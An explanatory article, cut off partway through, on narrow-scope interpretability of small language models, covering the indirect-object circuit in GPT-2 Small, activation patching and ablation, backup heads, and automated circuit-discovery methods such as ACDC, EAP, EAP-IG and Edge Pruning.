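# Narrow-Scope Interpretability: Locating Circuits, Unlearning and Editing in Small Language Models

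## What is narrow-scope interpretability?

Narrow-scope interpretability is the study of neural networks one behaviour at a time. Researchers look for the internal parts of a network that produce a chosen behaviour, and sometimes try to change those parts, without explaining the rest of the network. In the best-known example, a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers then try to find which parts of the model produced that answer and which could be removed without changing it.

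*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task as indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The behaviour is trivial by 2026 standards, but it is still worth studying because nobody wrote a rule for it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

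### How a transformer arrives at "Mary"

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. "Mary" and "John" are one token each, which keeps the example simple.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this:

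residual stream after the layer = residual stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

An attention head moves information between positions. At the final "to" in the example, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of what it reads from them, and adds the result to the residual stream at "to". The name "Mary" is a dozen tokens earlier, and only attention heads can move information about it to the final position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result back. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the routing of information mainly to attention heads and describes MLP blocks as often retrieving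 facts. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components.

A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the model computes from a particular input. Overwriting an activation therefore affects a single run, while changing a weight affects every later run that uses it.

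At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, which gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For the example sentence, the quantity that most studies track is

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

A positive value means that "Mary" is more probable than "John", and the ratio of their probabilities is e raised to the logit difference. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56. At that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, presumably because words like "the" or "his" can also follow "to".

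*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons to track the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" instead of the probability of "Mary". First, a component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure separates the choice between the two names from the general expectation that a name comes next. Second, because the final vector is a sum, each component adds a fairly definite amount to the logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can still mislead when a run favours "John", because crude damage to the model tends to lower the "John" logit, which raises the difference as if something had helped "Mary".

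### Finding the parts responsible

Localisation means finding which components or weights are responsible for a behaviour. The result is usually a circuit, which is a subset of the nodes and edges in the model's computational graph that is responsible for one behaviour. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects each node to every later node that can receive its output. The circuit that Wang and colleagues reported for the two-name task has 26 attention heads, which together detect the repeated name and copy the other one.

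Calling a component "responsible" is a causal claim, so testing it requires an intervention, in which we change the component's value and see how the output changes. The new value usually comes from a counterfactual input, a minimally changed prompt for which the right answer, or the information needed to find it, differs. The Mary and John sentence can be changed in many ways that test different things. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda.

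| Counterfactual sentence | Right answer | What the comparison can locate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When **Alice** and John went to the store, John gave an apple to | Alice | Where the model represents which name it is |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave an apple to | John | Components that track who receives the apple, by name or by position |
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Alice** gave an apple to | Either name | Components that depend on a name occurring twice |
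| When **Alice** and **Bob** went to the store, **Charlie** gave an apple to | Either name | Nearly everything the task uses |

None of these comparisons would reveal a component that only detects that the sentence is in English, because every sentence compared is in English. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for these methods, say that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual swaps in a random name, the task becomes preferring the right name to a random one, which is not quite the same as producing the right name.

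Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. With the second sentence in the table it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "..., Mary gave an apple to" and store the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head at the final "to" with the stored value, and let the later layers compute from there.

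The procedure takes two prompts and three forward passes, according to *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these techniques for non-experts. As an invented example, suppose the logit difference is +3.5 on the original sentence, −3.5 on the counterfactual, and +0.5 in the patched run. Then the head carries a good part of what distinguishes the two sentences. If the patched run stays at +3.5, either the head does not matter here or another component compensates for it. The researcher repeats the third step for every head and position of interest.

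The patch can also go the other way, from the original sentence into the counterfactual, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Putting counterfactual activations into the original run tests whether a component is necessary to keep the answer "Mary". Putting original activations into the counterfactual run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If two heads must both work to produce "Mary", breaking either one spoils the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough alone, breaking one has no effect, but restoring one brings the answer back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss components in one of these cases. Patching single components also misses some interactions between two components, because they can't be detected when only one of the two changes. *What Can Activation Patching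 Actually Establish?* (2026) works out this limit exactly for idealised cases.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model does without it. Something has to stand in for the missing output, and there are three common choices. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them in a common notation. If f(x) is the component's output on the sentence x, the replacement is:

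- **Zero ablation:** 0.
- **Mean ablation:** the average of f(x′) over many other sentences x′.
- **Resampling ablation:** f(x′) for a single other sentence x′.

Zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary. Later components may rely on a head's usual average output, so setting it to zero can do damage unrelated to Mary or John. Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy and used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, like the last row of the table. This average keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a head is outputting some name, but loses which name it is. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have removed too little. A name occurs twice in every one of them, so the average would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which the task depends on. Wang and colleagues also averaged only over sentences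 built on the same template, so that a given position always held the same part of speech.

Resampling ablation is the same operation as patching from a counterfactual into the original, but the term is used when the purpose is to knock a component out. As Mueller and colleagues explain, it has the advantage of only giving the component values that it actually takes on some input. Zeros and added noise can push the model into states that no text would produce, and its behaviour in those states may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

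### Explaining, editing and unlearning

Finding a circuit is often a step towards changing the model. People tend to discuss explaining, editing and unlearning a behaviour as if they were one aim, but each needs different evidence.

Explaining a behaviour does not change the model. An explanation of the two-name task succeeds if the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated (its faithfulness), and if ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) adds that the same components should recur across the task's sentences, and that the circuit should differ from those of unrelated tasks. A good explanation should also predict something new. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, then a passage that repeats both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions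 Mary again, and GPT-2 Small then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from under 1%. They concede that someone could have thought of such passages without knowing the circuit.

Editing changes a model to replace a learned answer with a new one. A fact the model has memorized, such as the sport a famous athlete plays, is a better example here than the two-name sentence, whose answer comes from the prompt. Much later work follows a pattern described in the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025). Kevin Meng and colleagues first used interventions to trace factual predictions to MLP blocks in the middle layers, then introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which modifies a specific association there. An edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to golf succeeds if the model answers "golf" however the question is phrased, draws the right consequences (his equipment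 now includes clubs), and still gives the correct sport for everybody else.

Unlearning changes a model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability and keeps the rest. The examples whose knowledge should go form the forget set, and those whose knowledge should stay form the retain set. At a minimum, the model should answer poorly on the forget set and as it did before on the retain set. This is not enough, because a model can stop giving an answer while the information stays in its weights. For example, an edited model that now says "golf" may still store the original answer. The relearning test is a stricter check. It involves training the model briefly on a little related material to see whether the supposedly lost knowledge comes back faster or more fully than the model would learn new knowledge.

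A good explanation can show where to cut without making the other two easy. Barez and colleagues caution that even a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control of the behaviour. One reason is compensation, where other components take over when one stops working. Another is that a patch changes a head's activations on one type of sentence, while a change to the head's weights affects every text in which that head does anything. The Mary and John experiment does not show what those texts are.

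### Why not explain the whole model?

Full mechanistic understanding would be an account of everything the model computes on all inputs. For GPT-2 Small, the account would have to cover recipes, computer code and song lyrics as well as sentences about apples, including what the 26 heads do when the text contains no names. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Narrow work pursues the practical goals without trying to cover arbitrary inputs. Leo Gao argues for pursuing full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), but grants that it has no watertight definition. One commenter on the essay objected that no person could hold that much detail, and that even a single certain answer about a model requires ruling out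 hidden structure everywhere else in it.

Researchers have two reasons to work narrowly, whatever they think of the larger aim. The first is that narrow tasks are easier to analyse. Wang and colleagues picked the two-name task partly because a very short procedure solves it: list the names, drop any that occur twice, and output what is left. A researcher who knows such a procedure knows what to look for. Most circuit-finding methods also explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues report that behaviours that span many tokens remain hard to analyse.

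The other reason is that a narrow result is measurable. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the right answer is one token, which makes scoring easy, and because its templates vary in controlled ways. Researchers can measure whether an intervention moves the logit difference and compare two methods on the same sentences. By contrast, Gao writes that the strongest metrics his field can devise for full understanding give every existing technique a score of zero. Narrow scores still depend on the scoring rule and the sentences. GPT-2 Small gets 99.3% when the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one, 92% when Mueller and colleagues let it generate the answer, and about 80% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. A patching result is also evidence only about prompts like those in the experiment.

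### What counts as a small model

"Small" covers models from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters (also called weights), up to open models with about 9 billion. Anyone can download an open model's weights. Mueller and colleagues, for instance, use GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). A researcher needs access to the weights and activations, and enough compute for thousands of runs.

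The range matters because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can explain how it does it. GPT-2 Small solved none of the addition problems in the benchmark and 6% of the simplest multiple-choice questions, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama got 95% and 92%. On the two-name sentences, GPT-2 Small did better, with 92% against Llama's 69%. Mueller and colleagues also suspect that a model this small may rely on different mechanisms from larger ones trained on more data, so a circuit in GPT-2 Small is at best a hypothesis about Llama. The number of parts grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The models that Li and Subramani analyzed have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. Counting individual neurons inside the MLP blocks instead gives 229,376 to 350,208 parts.

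## What does a circuit for one behaviour look like?

When Wang and colleagues published their circuit for the Mary and John sentences in 2022, it was to their knowledge the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Two other circuits found by hand, Greater-Than and Docstring, followed in 2023. These three are still the most concrete examples of what a circuit is. Other researchers have since repeated the tests with small changes and got different scores, reinterpreted some of the parts, and used the circuits as reference circuits for automated search.

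The two-name circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues put its share at 1.1% because they count every pairing of a head with a token position, and most of the 26 heads matter at only one position. Neither figure includes the 12 MLP blocks, which keep running in all the tests of the circuit. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

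| Type | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records which word came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Marks the name as a repeat and records where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Does the same by a longer route |
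| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the "Mary" logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the "Mary" logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies | Mostly raises the "Mary" logit once the name movers are gone |

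### One sentence, token by token

An attention head computes a query at the position where it will write, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and a key sets the weight on that key's position, and the head's output is a weighted mix of the values. An earlier component can therefore affect the head by changing the query, the keys or the values. Changes to the query or keys alter which positions the head reads from, and changes to the values alter what it copies from them.

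In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the circuit's first heads act at "went"; it has none at "Mary" or the first "John". At "went", the two previous-token heads record that the preceding word was "John". The circuit first uses this record four words later, at the second "John".

At the second "John", two groups of heads detect the repeat. The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", which carries a record that "John" came just before it. Later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do this. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, so one would expect them to promote "went" as the next word.

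The circuit does not use the words "gave an apple". At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) put about half of their attention on the second "John" and copy the information that earlier heads wrote there. The name movers compute their queries from the residual stream, which now contains this information, so they attend less to either "John". They put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this copying on names in general by passing each name through a name mover's weights. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

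What the S-inhibition heads pass on is partly a name ("avoid John") and partly a place ("avoid the fourth word"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of these heads from altered sentences, and found that a simple sum fits the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Here "position" is 1 if the signal points to the first "John" and −1 if it points to "Mary". "Name" is 1 for John, 0 for a random name and −1 for Mary. With both signals inverted, the measured logit difference was −3.16, so the model predicted "John" almost as strongly as it had predicted "Mary". Inverting only the position signal was enough to make "John" the more likely prediction, with a logit difference of −0.99. The short procedure that motivated the study, which drops any name that occurs twice, is therefore only a loose description, because GPT-2 Small mostly rules out a name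 by its position in the sentence.

Wang and colleagues traced this circuit backwards from the logits. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it cannot show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. They introduced path patching, in which the changed output reaches only one chosen destination. The researcher freezes every other head at its original value, records what the destination would have computed, and inserts that into a final run. Wang and colleagues first applied this method to the logits and found the name movers, then applied it to the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads, and so on back to "went".

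### The authors' own tests

Let F(X) be the average logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablate every head outside the set X. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56. They set three criteria for their circuit C.

The first is faithfulness, which means that F(C) is close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. However, a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1, so a high score does not show that a circuit includes everything relevant. Scores also depend on the test method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method, and that seemingly minor changes in method changed the scores a lot. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found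 that the published circuit gave the same answers as the full model on 99% of new prompts, but that equally large circuits that matched the model less well sometimes had better faithfulness scores.

Completeness is harder to satisfy. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, but if that mechanism is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works. Wang and colleagues therefore require |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit's heads. There are too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole head types gave small differences, but the circuit failed the test when a search added one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. This search found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the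 full model's score. One of the subsets it found contained heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, a mixture of three head types, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret the circuit's failure on it.

The last criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to be needed. A head meets it if removing that head noticeably changes the logit difference once some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but the change ranged from about 1% of the original logit difference for backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 to 37% for duplicate-token head 0.1. The test was lenient because the researchers could choose the most favourable set for each head.

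### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that write the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before were now writing "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers", although the cut-off was arbitrary. Four work much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

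Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover on their own set of prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their usual outputs, so they could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers alone therefore lowered the logit difference by 0.28, about a third of the 0.85 drop with the backups held fixed.

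Methods that rank components by the damage their removal does underrate both the name movers and their backups. Removing the name movers does limited damage because other parts of the model compensate, and removing the backups does little because they are mostly inactive in the intact model. Gong and colleagues instead scored heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the name movers are gone. This score ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model.

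Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training practice that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in models trained without it. Compensation also occurs outside two-name sentences. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, on a million tokens of ordinary training text. They found compensation for many heads in the later layers, though it was never complete.

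"Backup" suggests a spare part that switches on when the main one fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal value (a dose of +1) to the value they take when the two names trade places (−1). At a dose of 0, these outputs no longer favour either name. A spare part should stay idle until the signal is weak enough and then jump into action. For seven of the ten later heads that the change could reach, the contribution to the right answer instead followed a straight line:

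contribution = constant + γ × dose

All seven had a negative γ, meaning they supported the answer more as the name movers' signal shrank. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope (γ = −0.89), followed by backup head 11.2 (−0.13).

On this account, much of the apparent repair comes from 10.7, a head that normally suppresses the answer and does so less when the answer is less strongly predicted. This fits earlier work by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), who showed in *Copy Suppression* that 10.7 attends to earlier copies of whatever token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. If "Mary" is no longer the leading prediction, 10.7 should suppress it less. Ahmad and colleagues draw most of their evidence from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In those models, the straight line held for 68 of the 81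 parts (mostly single neurons) that the change could reach, and 52 of the 68 had a negative γ. The evidence for GPT-2 Small is weaker because it covers only ten heads on one task, and two of the seven no longer qualify if the fit leaves out the unmodified run. Single ablations understate the name movers' contribution whether the other heads switch on or gradually suppress the answer less.

### Greater-Than and Docstring

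Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible next token is any two-digit number above 32. They added up the probabilities of the valid years and subtracted those of the invalid ones, which gave 81.7% on average. The counterfactual sentence starts the war in 1701, which makes nearly every ending valid.

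In the circuit, a few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 first copy the "32" to the end of the sentence. The last four MLP blocks, 8 to 11, then turn it into a preference for larger numbers. Blocks 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after 32, block 11 favours roughly the first fifty of them, and block 8 mostly feeds the other three. When everything outside the circuit received the 1701 sentence, the score was still 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original. When the circuit received the 1701 sentence and everything else received the original, the score fell to −36.6%.

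Hanna and colleagues place the circuit's mechanism somewhere between a lookup table and a general ability to compare numbers. The circuit also handles price ranges, which suggests that it does more than recall memorized dates. But given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 Small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a start year after 1732.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak's Docstring circuit comes from a much smaller model, with four layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. A docstring is the description at the top of a Python function, often with one line for each argument. Suppose a function takes the arguments load, size, files and last, and its docstring has described load and size so far. The next line opens with ":param", and the model should continue with "files".

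The circuit does this by matching the parameters in the docstring to those in the function's first line. At the new ":param", head 1.4 acts as an induction head and fetches "size", the name that followed the previous ":param". Head 1.4 also has a second role in the function's first line, where it and head 2.0 pass "size" through the comma to the position of "files". Heads 3.0 and 3.6 then attend to the position that carries "size" and copy the name there, "files".

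The model also seems to have a second method, counting lines and picking the argument with the same number. Heimersheim and Janiak excluded this method by adding extra arguments to the function, so their circuit explains only one of the model's ways of doing the task. On these harder prompts, the full model chose the right argument 56% of the time and the eight-head circuit 42%, compared with 17% for guessing. Adding three more heads raised the circuit's accuracy to 58%, but their role is less clear.

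### What the hand-made circuits leave out

Each of these circuits explains answers to prompts built from a few templates. The two-name study used 15 templates and versions that swap the order of the first two names. In the passages that mention Mary twice, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary". The circuit as described does not cover this because the templates never include a second "Mary". Later researchers found other variants of the prompt that the circuit does not explain.

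The heads also have other uses. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on sequences of random tokens that repeat halfway through. Most of the name movers and backups helped predict the next token, while the negative name movers hindered the prediction. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of head 10.7's effect on ordinary web text, so deleting the head would affect far more than sentences about Mary.

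The largest gap in the circuit diagram is that it doesn't show what the MLP blocks contribute. In the two-name task, knocking out any single block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all eleven at once lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

Hanna and colleagues looked inside MLP block 10 and found that most of its 3,072 neurons had almost no direct effect on the task. No single neuron can compute "greater than", because each neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of preferences over the output years up or down, and the right pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the comparison. How the blocks use the start year is less clear. The model's internal representations of the years lie in order along a curve, which seems useful for comparing them, but removing the dimensions that contain the curve barely changed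 performance.

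## How are circuits found automatically?

Wang and colleagues traced the two-name circuit by running repeated rounds of path patching and deciding after each one where to look next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers still choose the behaviour, the prompts and the measure of success beforehand, and work out afterwards what the circuit's parts do.

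Most automatic methods choose edges rather than whole components, which gives a finer picture but requires a much larger search. GPT-2 Small has a total of 156 heads and MLP blocks but 32,491 edges. There are so many edges because every head has three inputs (for its queries, keys and values), and each input has its own edge from every component in the earlier layers. To remove an edge, the program replaces the sending component's output with its counterfactual value, but only for the receiving component.

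### Testing each edge

Conmy and colleagues called their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It works backwards from the output:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store the activations.
2. Take the component nearest the output and remove one of its incoming edges.
3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's. If the distance grew by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
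4. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component towards the input.

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next token, it multiplies the full model's probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the reduced model's probability, then adds up the results. It is zero only if the two models' predictions are identical. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

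On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. They included all of the circuit's five component types. The algorithm did worse on components that oppose the right answer. With the logit difference as its measure on the two-name task, it never recovered the negative name movers, because removing a head that lowers the "Mary" logit improves the score. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds.

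ACDC's results can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. If either of two edges is enough to produce "Mary", ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other is still enough, and then keeps the second. Conmy and colleagues found that order affected the results in one of their experiments, but the choice of measure and of counterfactual prompts had larger effects.

The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code. Each forward pass is also far slower in a model that size than in GPT-2 Small.

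### Estimating all the edges at once

A gradient tells us how fast the metric would change if we changed an activation slightly. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Neel Nanda used this to approximate activation patching, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

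estimated effect = (counterfactual activation − original activation) · gradient at the original activation

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. EAP averages the scores over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute score, and keeps as many of the top edges as the researcher wants. Each pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

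Averaged over the two-name, Greater-Than and Docstring tasks, EAP recovered the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did, even though EAP's estimates are poor. On the small Docstring model, they explained only 27% of the variation in the effects measured by real patching. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the edges and ACDC to examine the rest, a combination that beat EAP alone on Docstring.

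A toy example shows how a gradient can miss an important edge. Let an activation be a single number z and the metric be min(z, 1), which rises with z up to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose z is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.

- **Real patching** changes the metric from 1 to 0, so the effect is −1.
- **The plain gradient** at z = 3 is 0, because the metric is flat there. The estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.
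- **The average gradient** along the path from 0 to 3 is 1/3, because the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest. The estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1.

An attention head that puts nearly all its attention on "Mary" has a similar problem. Small changes to its query have almost no effect, although a large one could shift its attention to "John". Plain EAP also cannot use the KL divergence, because the divergence between the unmodified model and itself on the original prompt is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero.

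Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages gradients along a path. EAP-IG mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in m different proportions, runs the model forwards and backwards on each mixture, and uses the average gradient:

estimated effect = (counterfactual activation − original activation) · (1/m) × sum of the m gradients

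They set m to 5, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP. Five steps give only a rough approximation. In the toy example, they would fall at z = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and only the first is on the slope, so the estimate would be −0.6. Even with more steps, the method would not be exact in a real network, because an activation several layers in does not move along a straight line when the embeddings do. A variant mixes the activations themselves, one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of gradient computations by the number of layers, from 5 to about 60 for GPT-2 Small.

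Across six tasks on GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP circuits, and sometimes far better. On a task that involved continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because they left out the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, so many of the heads in the circuits had no input from the prompt. On the two-name task, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, whereas circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 80%. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG was better than EAP at picking out the few dozen edges that matter most, although it did not consistently estimate the size of an edge's effect more accurately.

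Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem without the extra passes. It keeps EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique first developed to show which pixels led to an image classifier's decision. The propagation rules treat the network's nonlinear steps as multiplication by fixed numbers. For example, they hold the attention weights constant at their values on the original prompt, and treat an MLP neuron's activation function as a constant ratio of output to input.

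In the toy example, the metric is 1 when z is 3, so such a rule would treat the metric as z/3. The coefficient is then 1/3 and the estimate is −1, which is correct. But if z were 2 on the counterfactual, real patching would have no effect, and the rule would give −1/3 where the plain gradient correctly gives 0. RelP is still an approximation, so its value depends on how well it works on real models.

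Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of two-name prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's correlation with real patching was 0.956, while the plain gradient's was 0.006. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. RelP needs as many passes as EAP, but it also requires choosing suitable rules for each type of model.

The choice between these approximations greatly affects which components end up in the circuit. Li and Subramani ran both EAP-IG and RelP on five models and six tasks. Of the components that appeared in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% appeared in both. In the two Gemma-2 models they tested, more than 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks.

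### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and its successors score each edge as if all the others stayed in place. Edge Pruning instead searches for a set of edges that works as a whole. Bhaskar and colleagues gave each edge from a component j to a component i an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, called a mask, and computed the receiver's input as

input to i = sum over all earlier j of [z × normal output of j + (1 − z) × counterfactual output of j]

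When an edge's mask z is 1, the edge is fully present, and when z is 0, it carries only counterfactual information. Training adjusts the masks and keeps the model's weights fixed. The objective minimizes the KL divergence from the full model and penalizes the number of edges. After training, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The method needs extra memory because each component reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program must store every output separately instead of keeping one shared running total.

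On a version of the two-name task with 30 templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also used it to study how CodeLlama-13B evaluates expressions made of "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". They found one circuit for prompts that explain the task and another for prompts that give worked examples. Each circuit matched the full model's performance with at most 0.04% of the model's edges, or about 1,550. The smaller circuit shared 62.7% of its edges with the larger one, which suggests that the model solves the task in much the same way with both kinds of prompt.

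| Method | How it judges an edge | Passes for each pair of prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | Removes it and measures the change | One forward pass per edge, about 32,500 for GPT-2 Small |
| EAP | Activation difference × gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | Activation difference × average of 5 gradients | 5 forward, 5 backward, plus forward passes to store activations |
| RelP | Activation difference × relevance coefficient | 2 forward, 1 backward |
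| Edge Pruning | Learns a mask together with all the others | 1 forward and 1 backward at every training step, plus forward passes for the full model and the counterfactual |

### Scoring a method

Early studies scored a search method by how many parts of a hand-made circuit it recovered. That works only for tasks someone has already analysed, and it counts the mistakes in the hand-made circuit as correct. A high score can also be misleading, because a circuit can share most of its components with the reference circuit and still reproduce the behaviour badly, as Hanna and colleagues found with EAP circuits.

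More recent comparisons rely on faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues, in their benchmark MIB, define it as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

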